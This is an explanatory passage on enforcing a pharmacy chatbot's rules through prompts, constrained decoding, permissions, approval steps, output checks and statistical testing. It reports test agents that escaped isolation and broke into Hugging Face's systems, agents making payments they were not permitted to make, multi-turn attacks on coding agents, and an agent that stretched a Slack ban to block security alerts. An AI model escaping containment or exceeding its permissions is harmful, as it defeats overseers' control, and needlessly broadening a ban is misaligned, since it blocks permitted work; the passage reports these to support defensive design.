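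Constrained decoding can greatly reduce accuracy in some models. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), Hermes-4-405B got 92.5% of its first attempts right with plain JSON and 35.0% with constrained decoding, while weaker models improved. Averaged over all the models, first-attempt accuracy changed by only 2 to 3 points on each of four kinds of document. The pharmacy's schema has two fields, so a provider is unlikely to reject it, but the developer should compare answers with and without constrained decoding before relying on it.

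### How much a safety prompt helps

No grammar can recognise every wording of a child's dose, so compliance with rule 6 depends on what the model writes. Prompts do make a large difference here.

Roshan and Nagesh (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems*, tested a coding assistant made up of cooperating agents. After they added about 500 tokens of security guidelines to each agent's prompt, the success rate of single-message attacks fell from 19.48% to 2.60%. The rate for attacks spread over several exchanges fell from 75.00% to 46.88%.

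The second pair of figures comes from 32 scenarios, of which attacks succeeded in 24 before the change and 15 after. With so few cases, the true rate after the change could plausibly be from about 31% to 64%. The prompt also made the remaining successful attacks take more messages. These attacks tended to look like the assistant's normal job, which a prompt can't simply forbid.

Security policies in the prompt also do less to make code secure when the model writes it over several turns. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) tested GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Adding a policy raised the share of its multi-turn programs that were both correct and secure from 26.7% to at most 30.5%, still below its share for a single request with no policy.

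In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be isolated during a test of their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that this tendency "can drop over 100x" with the system prompt and harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its actions) used in OpenAI's products. The baseline was a set of short, generic prompts of the kind OpenAI uses for research models.

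That is strong evidence that the setting around a model matters, but the prompt and the harness changed together, so the figure doesn't show how much the prompt contributed. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and doesn't give the underlying rates. A hundredfold drop from 50%, for example, would leave 0.5%, or 5,000 cases in a million. One passage attributes the drop to the ChatGPT harness, and another to the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

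Prompting has been compared directly with safety training, but only on a small scale. One informal experiment gave safety instructions to DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B and compared it with RealSafe-R1-8B, which had extra safety training. With suitable prompts, the prompted model's rate of refusing harmful requests came within 5% of the safety-trained model's. It also refused far fewer harmless requests. The safety-trained model refused 98% to 100% of a set of 50 harmless requests that looked dangerous.

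However, the two models differ in more than their safety training. One is built on Qwen3 and the other on Llama 3.1, and a limit on output length often cut off the Qwen3 model's answers on a separate knowledge test. Each condition had only three runs. The experiment also measured refusals of single requests only, so no user argued or tried again. It suggests that a prompt can work better than one clumsy example of safety training, but it is weak evidence about training in general.

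A model can also apply a written ban too broadly. Jacqui Muller, a researcher at Belgium Campus iTversity, describes an OpenAI coding agent that was told not to send Slack messages and interpreted the ban as including automated security alerts.

### Permissions, approval steps and output checks

Permissions limit what the model can read or do, whether or not it follows the prompt. For example, the pharmacy's program could look up an order only after the customer has typed the order number, and give the model only that order. The model then couldn't disclose any other. If the program instead copied every recent order into the prompt and relied on rule 8 to keep them private, each reply would carry some risk of a leak.

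Permissions are the best control for actions too. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark on payments by AI agents, includes a level where the prompt instructs the model to use its payment tool. In 51.6% of 3,408 multi-turn trials at that level, the model made a payment it wasn't permitted to make in its first turn, without an attacker having to persuade it. A payment system that independently checked the recipient and the amount would have blocked these payments regardless of the prompt.

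In an approval step, a person or a second model reviews a model's request before it is executed. A person might approve refunds, for example. OpenAI recommends an "auto-review" mode for Codex, in which a second model either blocks a risky action or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the tested runs from the Hugging Face incident. *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail* (2026) found that checking every step of a coding agent's work caught many more harmful cases than prompting the agent to refuse, though it still missed some. A reviewing model is also probabilistic, so it improves reliability but can't guarantee that a rule is enforced.

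Output checks look at a finished reply before the customer sees it. If the chatbot breaks a rule in a share $p$ of replies and the check misses a share $m$ of those violations, then a share

$$p \times m$$

gets through. With $p = 1\%$ and $m = 5\%$, that is 0.05%, or 500 in a million. The formula holds for any $p$ and $m$ measured on the same messages, but $m$ may be much higher for an unusual message, because the wording that confused the chatbot may confuse the check as well. For something exact, such as a word count, a few lines of code have $m = 0$. The developer must also decide what happens after a failure. If the program sends a fixed message whenever the check fails, a caught violation never reaches the customer.

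Code also has faults. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents got around their isolation partly by exploiting unknown vulnerabilities in supporting software, and OpenAI concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust". It recommends using several independent controls for each aim and giving every component only the access it needs. A pharmacy's chatbot with one lookup function has far fewer ways to escape its restrictions than a hacking agent, which is a good reason to keep the chatbot that simple.

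### Where each of the eight rules belongs

The table gives a reasonable allocation for the pharmacy. Every rule should stay in the prompt in some form, even where another control mainly enforces it, because a model already prompted toward the right reply seldom reaches the limit that control sets.

| Rule | Main control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Speak as the assistant | Prompt | Close to the model's default, and lapses do little harm |
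| 2. Reply in JSON | Decoding | A grammar can describe the format exactly |
| 3. At most 120 words | Prompt, with a count in code | Code can count words, but the model has to shorten the text |
| 4. Customer's language | Prompt | Mistakes are rare, obvious and easy to correct |
| 5. Decline other subjects | Prompt | It needs judgement, and an occasional lapse is tolerable |
| 6. No doses for children | Prompt and training, with an output check | It concerns meaning, and one error could injure a child |
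| 7. Overdoses | Prompt, decoding and code | Recognising an overdose takes judgement, but placing a number doesn't |
| 8. No order without its number | Permission | The model can't disclose a record it never receives |

For rule 3, the program can count the words and ask the model for a shorter version. If the second attempt has 130 words, the program might as well send it. A grammar could also cut the reply off at 120 words, but that might be in the middle of a warning.

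An instruction such as rule 7 can be divided among several controls. The pharmacy could define "urgent" to mean that the message may describe an overdose, and put that field first in the schema. Whenever the model writes `true`, the grammar can require "answer" to open with the emergency number. This also settles whether "first" in the original wording refers to the whole reply or to the "answer" field. The word count then applies only when "urgent" is `false`.

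The model then has only one judgement left to make, whether the father's message describes an overdose, and it can still get it wrong. It should probably reason in ordinary text before starting the JSON, so that it doesn't have to settle on an answer in its first few tokens. The simplest safeguard is to show the emergency number permanently above the website's chat window, which doesn't require a model.

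Rule 6 is the hardest to enforce. The pharmacy can withhold orders from the model but not doses, which the model learned in training. Neither code nor a second model will catch every wording. The rule also depends on an age that the customer may never mention.

The pharmacy could simplify the rule by forbidding the chatbot to state a dose for anyone. Then neither the chatbot nor the output check would have to work out the patient's age, and code could link adult customers to the printed leaflet. Some customers would lose a convenient answer. If that is unacceptable, rule 6 is the only one of the eight for which fine-tuning may be worthwhile, provided the training examples include indirect mentions of age. The output check should stay in place after fine-tuning.

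### Testing the whole chatbot

The developer should test the system that customers will use, with all eight rules in the prompt and the decoding and code switched on. Saving what the model wrote before the checks changed or blocked it also helps, because a good word counter could otherwise hide that the prompt has stopped working.

Testing a conditional rule requires both messages that should trigger it and messages that shouldn't. Mu and colleagues used the first kind in a stress test built on a real adventure-game prompt. They added up to 20 rules of the form "if this happens, output that", wrote user messages to trigger them, and checked the replies with simple functions. Performance fell towards zero as the number of rules grew, in line with the other results on following several rules at once. In the pharmacy example, a near miss that shouldn't trigger the rule would be a customer asking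 about the usual dose for herself and mentioning her son.

Overdose messages need their own result, as recommended earlier. If one message in 1,000 describes an overdose and the chatbot mishandles half of these, the failures amount to only 0.05% of all messages. That would meet a target of 0.1%, even though half the customers in danger get a bad reply.

The number of trials depends on the claim. If $n$ independent trials produce no failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$ when

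$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} \approx \frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

For a rate of 1%, this gives the 299 replies mentioned earlier. A longer test can allow a few failures. The table gives the approximate number of trials.

| Claimed failure rate | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
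| At most 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| At most 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

To pass such a test, a chatbot has to be considerably better than the claim. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.1% would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.01% would pass about 74% of the time. The developer also has to choose the number of trials in advance, because testing until the results look good would invalidate the claim.

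The trials have to be independent, too. Generating 100 replies to each of 30 messages gives 3,000 replies, but failures tend to recur on the same message, as they did with retries. If $m$ is the number of replies per message and $\rho$ is the correlation between failures on the same message, the test is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. With $\rho = 0.5$, those 3,000 replies are worth about 59. The pharmacy would learn much more from one reply to each of 3,000 different messages, which a language model can help to write.

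The replies also need grading. Code can check rules 2 and 3, but rule 6 needs a person or a model. Mu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a separate grading prompt for each chatbot, with that chatbot's rules marked, and its verdicts agreed with their own on 94% of 134 replies. That is good enough to compare two prompts, but in a test of 3,000 replies, a 6% error rate means about 180 wrong verdicts, while a chatbot that fails 0.1% of the time would produce only three failures. The model should therefore flag doubtful replies for a person to read, and someone should also read a sample of the replies it passed.

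Even a large test shows how a model behaves only in the kinds of conversation it includes. In one category of attack in *APort Vault*, a model with no outside control made 1 forbidden payment in 2,184 single-message trials. On its own, that result would support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 0.2%. When the same kind of attack took several messages, the model made 112 forbidden payments in 2,183 trials, or 5.1%. In most of the other categories, the extra messages made little difference. A pharmacy that tested rule 6 only on single questions could likewise underestimate how often its chatbot breaks the rule, so its test set should include parents who ask again and parents who reveal the child's age only after the chatbot has started to help.
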